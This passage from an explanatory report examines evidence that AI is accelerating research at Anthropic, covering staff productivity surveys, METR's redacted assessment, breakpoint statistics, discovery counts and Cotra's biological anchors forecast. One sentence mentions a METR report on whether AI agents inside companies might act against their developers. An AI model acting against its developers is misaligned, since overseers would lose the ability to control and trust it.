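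Even the answers about value may be too high. Seven people reported gains of at least 10 times on two or more of the value questions. METR was able to look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may be unusually interested in AI. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest answers of any group. They may have corrected for the usual error or overcorrected.

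Anthropic's staff have reported much larger gains. An earlier system card, the document a company publishes about a model's abilities and risks, gave a median of 2 times and a mean of more than 3 for heavy users, according to a thread that wunan quotes on LessWrong. By March 2026 the median answer was 4 times. In October, staff who used the company's most capable internal model put the figure at about 12 times on average in informal polls on Slack, a workplace chat service. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

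Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the October polls as very weak evidence. People had answered with little effort, and a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the company. Greenblatt had already doubted the fourfold figure in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He guessed that the true figure was about 1.55, and thought that well-informed employees would put it closer to 1.5 than to 4. His figure is also a judgment, and he had little confidence in it.

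### A survey that could lean the other way

Self-reports don't always exaggerate what AI can do. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development as very low. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools, rather than how much it sped up their work.

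In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticized this use of the survey. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so 16 people who each thought the chance was 49% would have produced the same result as 16 who thought it was zero. That difference is crucial to a claim of very low risk.

The wording may also have encouraged low answers. Anthropic opened the survey by telling employees that it was one of the company's main inputs for ruling a higher risk level in or out, and put the key question in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see". Five people still chose a higher answer than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted only those five, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, so METR objected that Anthropic had counted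 a missing answer as a negative one. The accurate result was 15 answers below 50% and one unknown.

The survey could not establish that the risk was very low, though that conclusion was probably right. METR agreed with it based on other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any credible report that the model had automated a field of research after months of public use.

### From one worker to a company

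Suppose a programmer works 40 hours a week, half of it on writing code and half on everything else, such as meetings and deciding what to build. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the same work takes 2 hours of coding and 20 hours of everything else. The programmer finishes it in 22 hours instead of 40, which is about 1.8 times as fast. In general, if AI speeds up a fraction f of the work by a factor s, the speedup of the whole is

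1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If coding takes half of a programmer's time, then even reducing coding time to zero would make the programmer only twice as fast. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. To be 12 times as fast, someone with a 40-hour week would have to finish the same work, including every meeting and decision, in 3 hours and 20 minutes. Some of the people who answer "12 times" are probably thinking of the tasks where they use AI most.

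The same calculation applies to the whole company. If half the time it takes to develop a new model is programmers' work and the other half is waiting for computers to run experiments, making the programmers 1.8 times as fast makes the company only about 1.3 times as fast. Reviewing AI's work can also become a bottleneck. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their AI agents produce. *Vibe Coding* cites records from 22,000 developers at various companies, in which individual gains persisted but review times and bugs per developer grew several times faster.

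Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, and at Anthropic they evidently haven't. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors added 8 times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If every piece of code still needed its old share of other work, and that work took half the time, output of code could at most have doubled. Kwa (2026), the first author of METR's original time-horizon study, therefore uses a formula in which extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work:

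uplift = M^β

M is the growth in code, and β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. If M is 8 and β is 0.5, the uplift is 2.8. The value of β is a judgment, roughly the median of what people Kwa asked considered reasonable. With the same M, the uplift would be 1.9 if β were 0.3 and 4.3 if β were 0.7.

The formula also assumes that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one. Kwa doubts this, partly because developers in the 2025 trial wrote more lines for similar tasks when they used AI. If the code is 1.8 times as long as it needs to be, the uplift falls to about 2. Researchers may also write barely useful code, or write more code because it has become fun. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagree.

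Kwa then adjusts for computing power, using Greenblatt's suggestion that the speed of research rises with researchers' speed to the power of 0.55. An uplift of 2.8 for researchers then becomes 1.8 for research as a whole, and doubling the pace of research requires an uplift of 3.5 for researchers. The exponent is also uncertain. With it, a fourfold speedup of staff makes research 2.1 times as fast, while Greenblatt's post on Anthropic's survey gives a factor of 1.75 for AI progress.

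If staff were 12 times as productive, the same exponent would make Anthropic's research almost 4 times as fast. METR estimates, over a longer period, that the company's progress is about twice as fast as before. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 stated that internal measures did not yet show a sustained doubling caused by AI. The polls are therefore hard to reconcile with the company's results, unless most of the gain has yet to appear in those results. OpenAI also expects its overall progress to lag behind the growth in its code and experiments, because research has many other bottlenecks.

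### Whether the trend in self-reports is informative

A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high still shows correctly how much weight someone has gained. Similarly, staff might always overstate their uplift, but a rise from 4 to 12 would still show that AI is helping them much more than before, provided the error stays constant. It isn't obvious what "constant" means here.

In the 2025 trial, developers believed tasks took 80% as long with AI as without it, but the tasks took 119% as long. The true time was 1.49 times what they believed, or 39 percentage points more. The table shows what larger self-reported speedups would become if they were off by the same ratio or the same difference.

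| Reported speed | True speed if the ratio is constant | True speed if the gap in points is constant |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 2 times | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 4 times | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 6 times | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| 12 times | 8.1 | 2.1 |

Both versions fit the trial exactly, but they give very different estimates for October 2026. When reports double from 6 to 12, the true speed also doubles under the first version but rises by less than a fifth under the second. Neither is reliable for Anthropic, whose staff have different jobs and better tools than the developers in the trial. In both versions a higher report means a higher true speed, so the trend can show whether true speed is rising or falling, but not by how much.

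If the error grows, even the direction becomes doubtful. Kwa expects wordy code to inflate the figures by a roughly constant factor, but thinks the error from people spending time on the wrong tasks probably gets worse as uplift increases. The gap between speed and value may also widen, because better AI makes more low-value projects quick enough to be tempting. People who haven't programmed without AI for a year may find it harder to estimate how long a task would take by hand.

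Measuring a trend also requires asking similar people the same question. METR counted fewer than 20 respondents in Anthropic's surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and 130 in the Slack poll for Claude Mythos Preview. The figure of 4 is a median, while the October figure of 12 is a mean, which a few very large answers can raise. In the earlier system card, the mean was more than one and a half times the median, so part of the apparent rise from 4 to 12 may come from comparing two different statistics.

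In early 2026, METR surveyed people using the same question for three dates. The median answers were 1.3 times for March 2025, from memory, 2 times for March 2026, and a forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027. The 2025 figure is close to the 1.25 times that developers in the trial believed at the time, which suggests that people remember their impressions fairly consistently, but not that the impressions are accurate.

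Evidence that doesn't depend on workers' opinions also suggests that AI is saving programmers more time. Epoch AI asked AI models to estimate how long each day's published work by 41 contributors to OpenAI's programming tool Codex would have taken without AI. The estimate exceeded 24 hours on 8% of contributors' days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, since without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

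A company could find out whether the error is constant by repeating the 2025 trial on a small scale every few months. It would give some of its staff a fixed set of tasks, flip a coin to decide whether AI is allowed for each one, and ask them afterwards how much AI had helped. To reduce selection bias, METR is considering experiments with fixed tasks, and shorter experiments with higher pay. Such experiments may become more expensive as AI improves, because someone has to do about half of the tasks without it.

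## Whether AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic

METR used Anthropic's internal records to study how fast the company's models were improving, which staff ratings of their own speed can't show. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, concludes that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the text, and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

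### What METR examined

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Chan and Huamani write in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the team focused on whether the growth of Anthropic's capabilities had accelerated and how much of any acceleration was due to AI.

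Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, training records, staff surveys, and figures on computing power, headcount and the amount of code written. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR as calling this access unprecedented, although Anthropic held back a few items it considered too sensitive. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. Even the measured part of the study therefore relies on scores that Anthropic provided.

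METR reached its main findings in different ways. AECI is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Finding | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of Anthropic's AECI scores since October 2025, relative to before | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Statistical estimate |
| The same comparison with all developers' models | 1.4 times | Statistical estimate |
| Overall pace on well-specified tasks, relative to March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times | Judgment |
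| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | Perhaps 80% | Judgment |

METR added that it would not be surprised if the true overall figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. That range reflects the team's uncertainty after weighing everything it had seen. Mowshowitz calls it a confidence interval, but METR did not calculate it or attach a probability to it. According to Brinsa, the team was not unanimous.

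### How to estimate a change in slope

To test whether progress has sped up, an analyst can fit two straight lines that meet at a chosen date, called the breakpoint:

score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − T)

Here t is time and T is the breakpoint. The slope is b before T and b + c after it, so progress has accelerated by a factor of (b + c)/b. A computer finds the values of a, b and c that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the lines and the real scores. The analyst usually chooses T, and this factor can depend heavily on that choice.

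Suppose a company finishes a model every three months. Scores rise by exactly 3 points per model through the ninth, and the tenth model scores 6 points above that trend. These ten scores support very different estimates of how much progress has accelerated.

| Breakpoint | Slope after, relative to slope before |
|---|---|
| 3 months before the tenth model | 3.0 times |
| 9 months before | 1.6 times |
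| 15 months before | 1.4 times |

The second slope depends only on the exceptional model if the breakpoint is late, but on an average of that model and ordinary ones if it is early. Published figures for Claude Mythos Preview show the same problem, with an estimated acceleration of 1.86 times using one breakpoint and 4.28 times using another.

Picking the breakpoint after looking at the graph also raises the risk of a false alarm. If an analyst tried ten breakpoints, each with a 5% chance of showing a "significant" change where none existed, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 40%. Tests on overlapping data tend to agree, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 5%. An interval calculated for one fixed breakpoint does not account for trying several.

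METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is narrow in a similar way. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and leaves out the choice of which models to include. The index also involves a choice, because it has no natural unit and its designers have to infer how hard each benchmark is and how able each model is from the results. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimated acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and most versions fitted the data about equally well.

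Anthropic's progress over the past year would have taken between 13 and 35 months at the earlier pace, depending on that assumption. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* emphasizes that almost every version of METR's analysis found a speedup of around two times. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the versions reuse the same models and scores, so they can't all count as separate confirmations.

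### A single jump or a faster trend

The philosopher Toby Ord read the scores differently, and 80,000 Hours considers his reading the strongest criticism of the study. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and a larger run usually brings a one-time jump in ability. If later runs don't keep growing at the same unusual rate, progress should return to roughly its old pace from a higher starting point. Allowing for such a jump, Ord found an acceleration of about 1.4 times.

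More models can help distinguish a jump from a lasting change. Suppose the company in the example above finishes three more models, each again 3 points better than the one before. The fit with the latest breakpoint now gives 1.4, down from 3.0. If the slope had really changed, the figure would have stayed high.

METR's estimate included newer models that had not been released. The Indian Express reports that three of them, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 in the study, finished training between July and October 2026. Since such models had no public release date, METR dated them by when most Anthropic employees could use them. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of 1.7 times, and Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher because it included the unreleased models. The rise from 1.7 to 1.9 as new models were added is hard to explain by one jump alone.

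The new models may be part of a series of larger training efforts, so Ord's reading is still possible. But even his figure of 1.4 times is an acceleration. At that pace, a year brings about as much progress as 17 months did before, which would be remarkable in most industries.

Outsiders could not have seen the later part of the trend. Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looks only at public models can argue that capabilities jumped at Mythos but otherwise improved at the same pace. Marcus made a similar argument in May, citing a graph by Naam showing Mythos not far above the trend in Epoch AI's broader index. That was reasonable given the data available then, but one model's closeness to a trend is weak evidence of how fast later models would improve.

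### Testing rival curves on unseen data

A line with a bend always fits past data at least as well as a straight one, because it has more freedom to follow the points. A fairer test is how well each line predicts data left out of the fit. A curve that merely follows noise will do badly on this test. Epoch AI ran it on four measures of AI capability, comparing several candidate curves, such as a straight line and a hyperbola.

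Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, and an index built from mathematics benchmarks. The time horizon result is the most striking, because acceleration on a logarithmic scale means that the time horizon has been taking less and less time to double.

Many of the same models contribute to all three measures, so the results are not fully independent. Epoch AI also attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which arrived in September 2024, more than a year before METR's breakpoint. Its test therefore supports the claim that AI progress can speed up, but it does not confirm that the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled since October 2025.

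METR compared the recent pace with the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, a period that began six months before the first reasoning models. If progress sped up partway through that period, the pace just before October 2025 was already above the average, and some of the doubling would have happened before METR's breakpoint.

### Other explanations

Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals. In the figures Kaplan published in December, OpenAI's o3 scored 149 on AECI, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from the same half-year, scored 140. A company that starts behind can improve faster than the industry without speeding up the industry's progress. This would explain why the acceleration falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes everyone's models.

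METR also considered that the 1.4 might reflect Anthropic tuning its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies did. If rivals' early scores overstated their models' abilities, the industry's earlier trend line is too steep, which makes the later change look too small. Anthropic's own 1.9 would then be the better guide. The economist Karthik Tadepalli used public data to try to check the catching-up explanation. He expected to cast doubt on METR's result but came away convinced of it, according to 80,000 Hours.

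Higher spending is another possible cause of the acceleration. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in the part of 2026 he covers. More revenue pays for more computing power. But METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

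Steady growth in training compute can explain a steady rise in scores but not an acceleration. METR saw the records and found no change in compute growth that would account for the acceleration. But its statement covers only training, and companies also spend money on experiments, data and people. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, according to Brinsa. 80,000 Hours answers that a burst of hiring or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not have sustained it for a year. This seems to dismiss hiring too quickly, since a company whose revenue keeps multiplying can also keep hiring.

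A slow earlier period would also inflate the result. According to Infobae, one of METR's own caveats is that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low. If Anthropic's normal pace was 30% higher than its pace in those years, the 1.9 falls to about 1.5. OpenAI's pretraining loss may have the same problem, since it also fell quickly after a long period in which it hardly moved.

The last difficulty is that AECI measures tasks whose answers are easy to grade. According to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning works best on such tasks and is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to appear, such as in choosing a research direction. Benchmark scores could therefore accelerate more than useful research ability does. Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientist who co-wrote the essay against extinction percentages, was not surprised that models still do worse on open-ended tasks.

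Benchmarks can also miss progress. METR noticed that scores on mathematics tests had not sped up much, even while AI was solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Once the best models score close to the maximum on a test, their scores can't rise much further, and METR warned that this was increasingly true of Anthropic's benchmarks.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

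METR had to infer the effect of AI from timing, interviews and the elimination of other causes, because nobody can run Anthropic for a year with AI and again without it. The acceleration began around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. Staff described trying many more ideas than before, when each took a day or two to implement. According to Anthropic's own figures, cited by 80,000 Hours, Claude did almost none of the company's research work end to end in early 2026 and about a quarter of it by August, under human supervision.

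This evidence is consistent with METR's guess of about 80%, but also with other numbers. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the figure, and most of METR's reasoning for it is redacted.

If the 80% is AI's share of the extra progress, AI alone has less than doubled the pace. Doubling adds 100% of the old pace, with AI accounting for 80 points and other causes for 20. Without the additional help from AI, Anthropic would be improving at 1.2 times its old pace, so AI would have multiplied the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. If the true acceleration were only 1.4 times and the 80% still held, AI's multiplier would be about 1.3.

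METR's 80% figure is for October 2026. METR thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025, so AI's share over the whole year was presumably smaller. The figure also excludes any contribution AI made before October 2025, because that is already part of the old pace.

AI helped mostly as an assistant. Bot Mutiny reports METR's view that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, although researchers had seen "signs of life".

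### Discoveries that outsiders can count

If AI is making researchers much faster, there should be signs of it outside the companies. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looks for a change in slope in public records of discoveries, using January 2026 as a possible breakpoint.

The clearest acceleration is in security flaws. The 2026 counts stop between late June and mid-August, so the last column below converts them to annual rates.

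| Software | Flaws in 2025 | Flaws in 2026 to date | Annual rate relative to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 | 8.3 times |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 | 10.9 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 | 2.5 times |

Counting flaws somewhat exaggerates the change, because serious flaws have generally increased less than minor ones. In one database, the number of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited grew by only 10% in the first half of 2026, while the total grew by 45%. The cause of the increase is also unclear outside the smaller projects. AI was credited with finding 42% of cURL's new flaws but only about 1% of Microsoft's.

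METR found that progress in mathematics had probably accelerated, but modestly. Monthly submissions of combinatorics papers roughly doubled between January and July, and AI had helped settle three problems on well-known lists. That part of the analysis was soon out of date, because AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem the following month.

The third category, optimization, bears most directly on AI research, and METR found no clear acceleration there. It followed seven records, including the time needed to train a small language model to a fixed loss and the strength of the chess program Stockfish on fixed hardware. Stockfish has gained about 50 points a year on the Elo chess rating scale. If that pace had doubled in January, the program would have gained about 30 extra points by August. The independent tester plays 20,000 games with every new version, which should be enough to detect such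 a change. Other records are less informative. The developer of one program for solving planning problems publishes its speed only once a year, so any improvement from 2026 could still be missing.

METR called the absence of acceleration "somewhat of a puzzle", because researchers had reported using AI to break records on several optimization problems cheaply. It suggested that people may have spent far more money on finding security flaws, that AI may be better suited to some fields than others, and that companies may keep their improvements secret. Anthropic has also limited how much its released models help build frontier language models.

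Secrecy could explain why this result differs from the doubling at Anthropic three months later, but that explanation would work equally well if the doubling were an artifact of benchmarks. The public record therefore neither confirms nor refutes METR's later conclusion. It does show that AI can become much more capable without speeding up every kind of research.

### A threshold of exactly two

Before METR became involved, Anthropic's safety policy already included a warning threshold, the point at which AI speeds up research enough to produce two years of progress in one. Reaching it commits Anthropic to stronger security and closer monitoring of its own AI development.

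In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

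The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far too small for any of these methods to detect. With a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, the data can't establish whether the pace has doubled. The answer may also depend on whether the definition counts causes other than AI, because on METR's central guesses, AI alone multiplied the pace by about 1.7.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. METR also judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic later stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had crossed the threshold, based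 partly on what it expected from its next models, according to 80,000 Hours.

### What Anthropic removed, and why

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. The public version omits specifics about several key measures, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It warned that much of the undisclosed evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

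Such extensive redaction can sometimes be avoided. METR stated that, except where noted, no redacted information mattered to the conclusions of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But that report examined whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers, and evidence on that subject may be less useful to a competitor.

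Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who leads much of the company's safety work, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details are commercially sensitive, and that publishing what drives the acceleration could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the danger METR is worried about. He said Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

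The argument about a roadmap is partly convincing. If one training method explains half the acceleration, describing it would probably help rivals. The argument is less convincing for results that don't reveal the method, such as how much computing power Anthropic saves each year for a given level of performance. McCandlish's two reasons also both favor redaction, so outsiders can't tell how much of it serves safety and how much protects a business.

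Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but thinks the report was worth having even with them. He endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the full version. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the broader complaint that Anthropic has released less detailed data about AI's work inside the company than OpenAI has.

The redactions also make METR's conclusion harder to criticize. When Ord questioned the benchmark trend, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the benchmark scores were the main evidence Anthropic had left unredacted, but not METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR does say that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. But Shlegeris's reply would mean that a critic can refute all the published evidence without refuting the conclusion. That is uncomfortable, because many forecasters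 have already changed their predicted dates in response to the claim.

METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. Any forecast that extends the acceleration into 2027 depends on that finding, but METR says its understanding changed several times during the study, and Anthropic redacted the analysis supporting the finding.

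### What trust in an evaluator can replace

Readers have fairly good reasons to trust METR's honesty. It accepts no payment from the companies it assesses, though they give it free use of their models. It controlled its own methods and conclusions. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its claims, and in November it again contradicted the company's public account.

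Bot Mutiny also reports reasons for caution. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. Anthropic's incentives are mixed, since investors may welcome faster progress while its own policy makes that progress burdensome.

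Readers would gain little by checking facts that an honest evaluator can check for them. METR, for example, can confirm that the unreleased models' scores appear in Anthropic's records, that training compute did not grow unusually fast, and that staff said what the report attributes to them.

Honesty helps much less when the evidence is hard to interpret, because honest researchers still make mistakes. Outsiders could correct DeepMind's scaling law because DeepMind had published a chart of its results. They can't check the evidence Anthropic has removed for a similar mistake, and reasonable people who saw the same evidence might disagree about the 80%.

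A second evaluator could test how much the conclusion depends on METR's judgment. It would receive the same records under the same confidentiality rules and record its own estimates before seeing METR's. If it put AI's share at 30%, readers would learn that the evidence leaves the question open, even though they couldn't see the evidence themselves. Anthropic could also agree to publish the redacted parts after a fixed delay, once they no longer help competitors. METR saw forecasts of how a future model would perform. If a copy of those forecasts were sealed and then opened when the model comes out, everyone could compare them with the result.

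## Estimating the date of advanced AI from the human brain and evolution

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, who then worked at the foundation Open Philanthropy, published a forecast usually called the "biological anchors" report. It estimates when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and its median date was 2052. Outsiders could check the forecast because it came with 169 pages of reasoning, a spreadsheet and computer code. In the announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020), Cotra warned that many of the inputs were not yet settled.

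### From a brain to a date

Cotra estimated how many arithmetic operations it would take to train an advanced AI system with 2020 methods, and then when a developer could pay for that many. Nobody could measure the number of operations needed, so Cotra estimated it from the one known example of general intelligence, the human brain. Scott Alexander explains the steps in *Biological Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022).

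A brain has about 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons. Each passes on a signal about once a second, and a signal does roughly the work of one operation, so a brain performs perhaps 10^15 operations a second. Growing up takes about 10^9 seconds, so a brain performs about 10^24 operations in that time. That was barely more than OpenAI had used to train GPT-3, which was clearly not transformative. Cotra therefore raised the figure to about 10^28 and gave it little weight.

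Evolution is at the other extreme. Animals with neurons have existed for about 10^16 seconds. If 10^20 of them were alive at any one time, and each performed 10^5 operations a second, as a nematode worm does, evolution used 10^41 operations.

Three more estimates start from the size of the brain. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would need about ten times the brain's operations per second, because human designs are often less efficient than nature's. Judging by existing neural networks, such a model would have about 10^15 parameters. Scaling laws then imply that training it would take 10^30 operations or more, in proportion to the model's "horizon". The horizon is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change improved the model, which might be a second for predicting the next word and years for running a company. This is different from METR's time horizon. Cotra considered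 short horizons of up to 17 minutes, medium ones of up to 12 days and long ones of up to 32 years.

The last estimate, based on the genome, assumes a model that works as fast as a brain, learns over a long horizon, and has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. The table gives the medians from Epoch AI's 2022 summary of the report, with the weights Alexander lists.

| Comparison | Operations needed | Weight |
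|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six figures are much too low. Epoch AI's summary swaps two of the weights, listing 15% for short horizons and 20% for long ones.

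Cotra then projected when a developer could afford these amounts of computation. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the operations needed every two to three years, and that the price of an operation would halve every two and a half years. The most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, doubling every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output. Together, these assumptions implied a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

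### Which inputs were measured

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Brain's operations per second | 10^15, within a range of 10^13 to 10^17 | Measurements of synapses and signals, with a judgment about how much work each signal does |
| Extra operations for a human design | 10 times | Loose analogy with other natural and artificial devices |
| Lifetime, genome, evolution or network | 10^28 to 10^41 operations | Loose analogy |
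| Training needed for a given model size | A scaling law | Measurement, extended to models 10,000 times as large as GPT-3 |
| Horizon | 1 second to 32 years | Judgment |
| Weights | 5% to 30% | Judgment |
| Progress in algorithms | Halving every 2 to 3 years | Measurement of image recognition, lengthened by judgment |
| Chip prices | Halving every 2.5 years | Measured trend, adjusted by judgment |
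| Spending | $1 billion in 2025, then doubling every 2 years | Trend until 2025, then judgment and comparison with projects such as the Manhattan Project |

Judgment affected even the measured inputs. Chip prices had recently been halving every three to four years, but Cotra expected new chips to restore an older, faster trend. The main source on algorithms was a 2020 study in which Hernandez and Brown retrained six image-recognition models. By 2019, matching the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 model, took 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet had needed, which is a halving every 16 months.

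Cotra lengthened the 16 months to between two and three years because progress towards a transformative model might be slower than progress on a fixed benchmark. Researchers can't work directly on a model that does not exist, as they can on a benchmark. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't determine how much time to add. Cotra said so, and admitted to having done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends".

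### Changing one input at a time

A sensitivity analysis shows how much a result depends on each input, by changing one and keeping the others fixed. Cotra's spreadsheet makes a simplified version easy. In 2025 a dollar buys 4 × 10^17 operations, so $1 billion buys 4 × 10^26. A neural network with a medium horizon, the comparison with the most weight, needs 75 million times as many, which is 26.2 doublings. Growth in spending supplies half a doubling a year and cheaper chips supply 0.4. If algorithms halve the requirement every h years, starting in 2020, the wait after 2025 is the t that solves

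0.5t + 0.4t + (t + 5)/h = 26.2

If h is 2.5 years, t is 18.6. Spending reaches its ceiling of 1% of output shortly before then, which delays the date slightly, to 2044. Reducing h to nine months, with the other inputs unchanged, lowers t to 8.7 and moves the date ten years earlier, to 2034.

| Comparison | Date if h = 2.5 years | Date if h = 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 2027 | before 2025 |
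| Neural network, short horizon | 2037 | 2030 |
| Genome | 2040 | 2032 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 2044 | 2034 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 2054 | 2037 |
| Evolution | 2070 | 2044 |

These dates won't exactly match the report's 2052 because they leave out the wide range around each estimate, Cotra's limits on total progress in algorithms, and the 10% chance that every comparison is too low. The limits matter more at the faster pace, which would have to continue until 2034 and make algorithms about 300,000 times as efficient as in 2020.

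The brain comparison would have to be about 7,000 times too high to affect the date as much as the change in h. Cotra had researched h less than the other inputs, but it mattered more than the strangest one, the evolution estimate, which treats every animal as a worm. With fast progress in algorithms, even that estimate, to which readers naturally objected, gives 2044.

In a 2022 sensitivity test, Alexander changed the weights, lowered the cap on spending to 0.1% of output, slowed economic growth and chip progress, and assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing requirement every 1.5 years. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that the changes didn't do much. He missed a large effect because faster algorithms pulled the date earlier while most of the other changes pushed it later.

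Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organization Apollo Research also changed several inputs together. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, he assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every 1.3 to 1.6 years and that a model would need fewer operations than a brain. He also gave much less weight to evolution and the genome. With these changes, his median was 2036. He criticized Cotra for using single values for the pace of chips and algorithms, which made the forecast look more certain than it was.

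### How the projections compare with later data

By 2025, researchers could compare Cotra's projections with five years of data. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026) relies on John Crox's comparison, which uses Epoch AI's estimates. Cotra had expected effective computation, which combines the quantity of computation with the efficiency of algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold a year.

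Most of the error came from underestimating progress in algorithms. Cotra expected them to become 1.3 times as efficient each year, but Epoch AI estimated 3 times, which is 2.3 times as much. The quantity of computation also grew about 1.3 times as fast as expected, partly because developers trained their models for longer, which Cotra hadn't modeled. Multiplied together, these two factors account for the whole threefold gap. The projections of spending and chip prices were close, even though Cotra made them before the boom in data centers.

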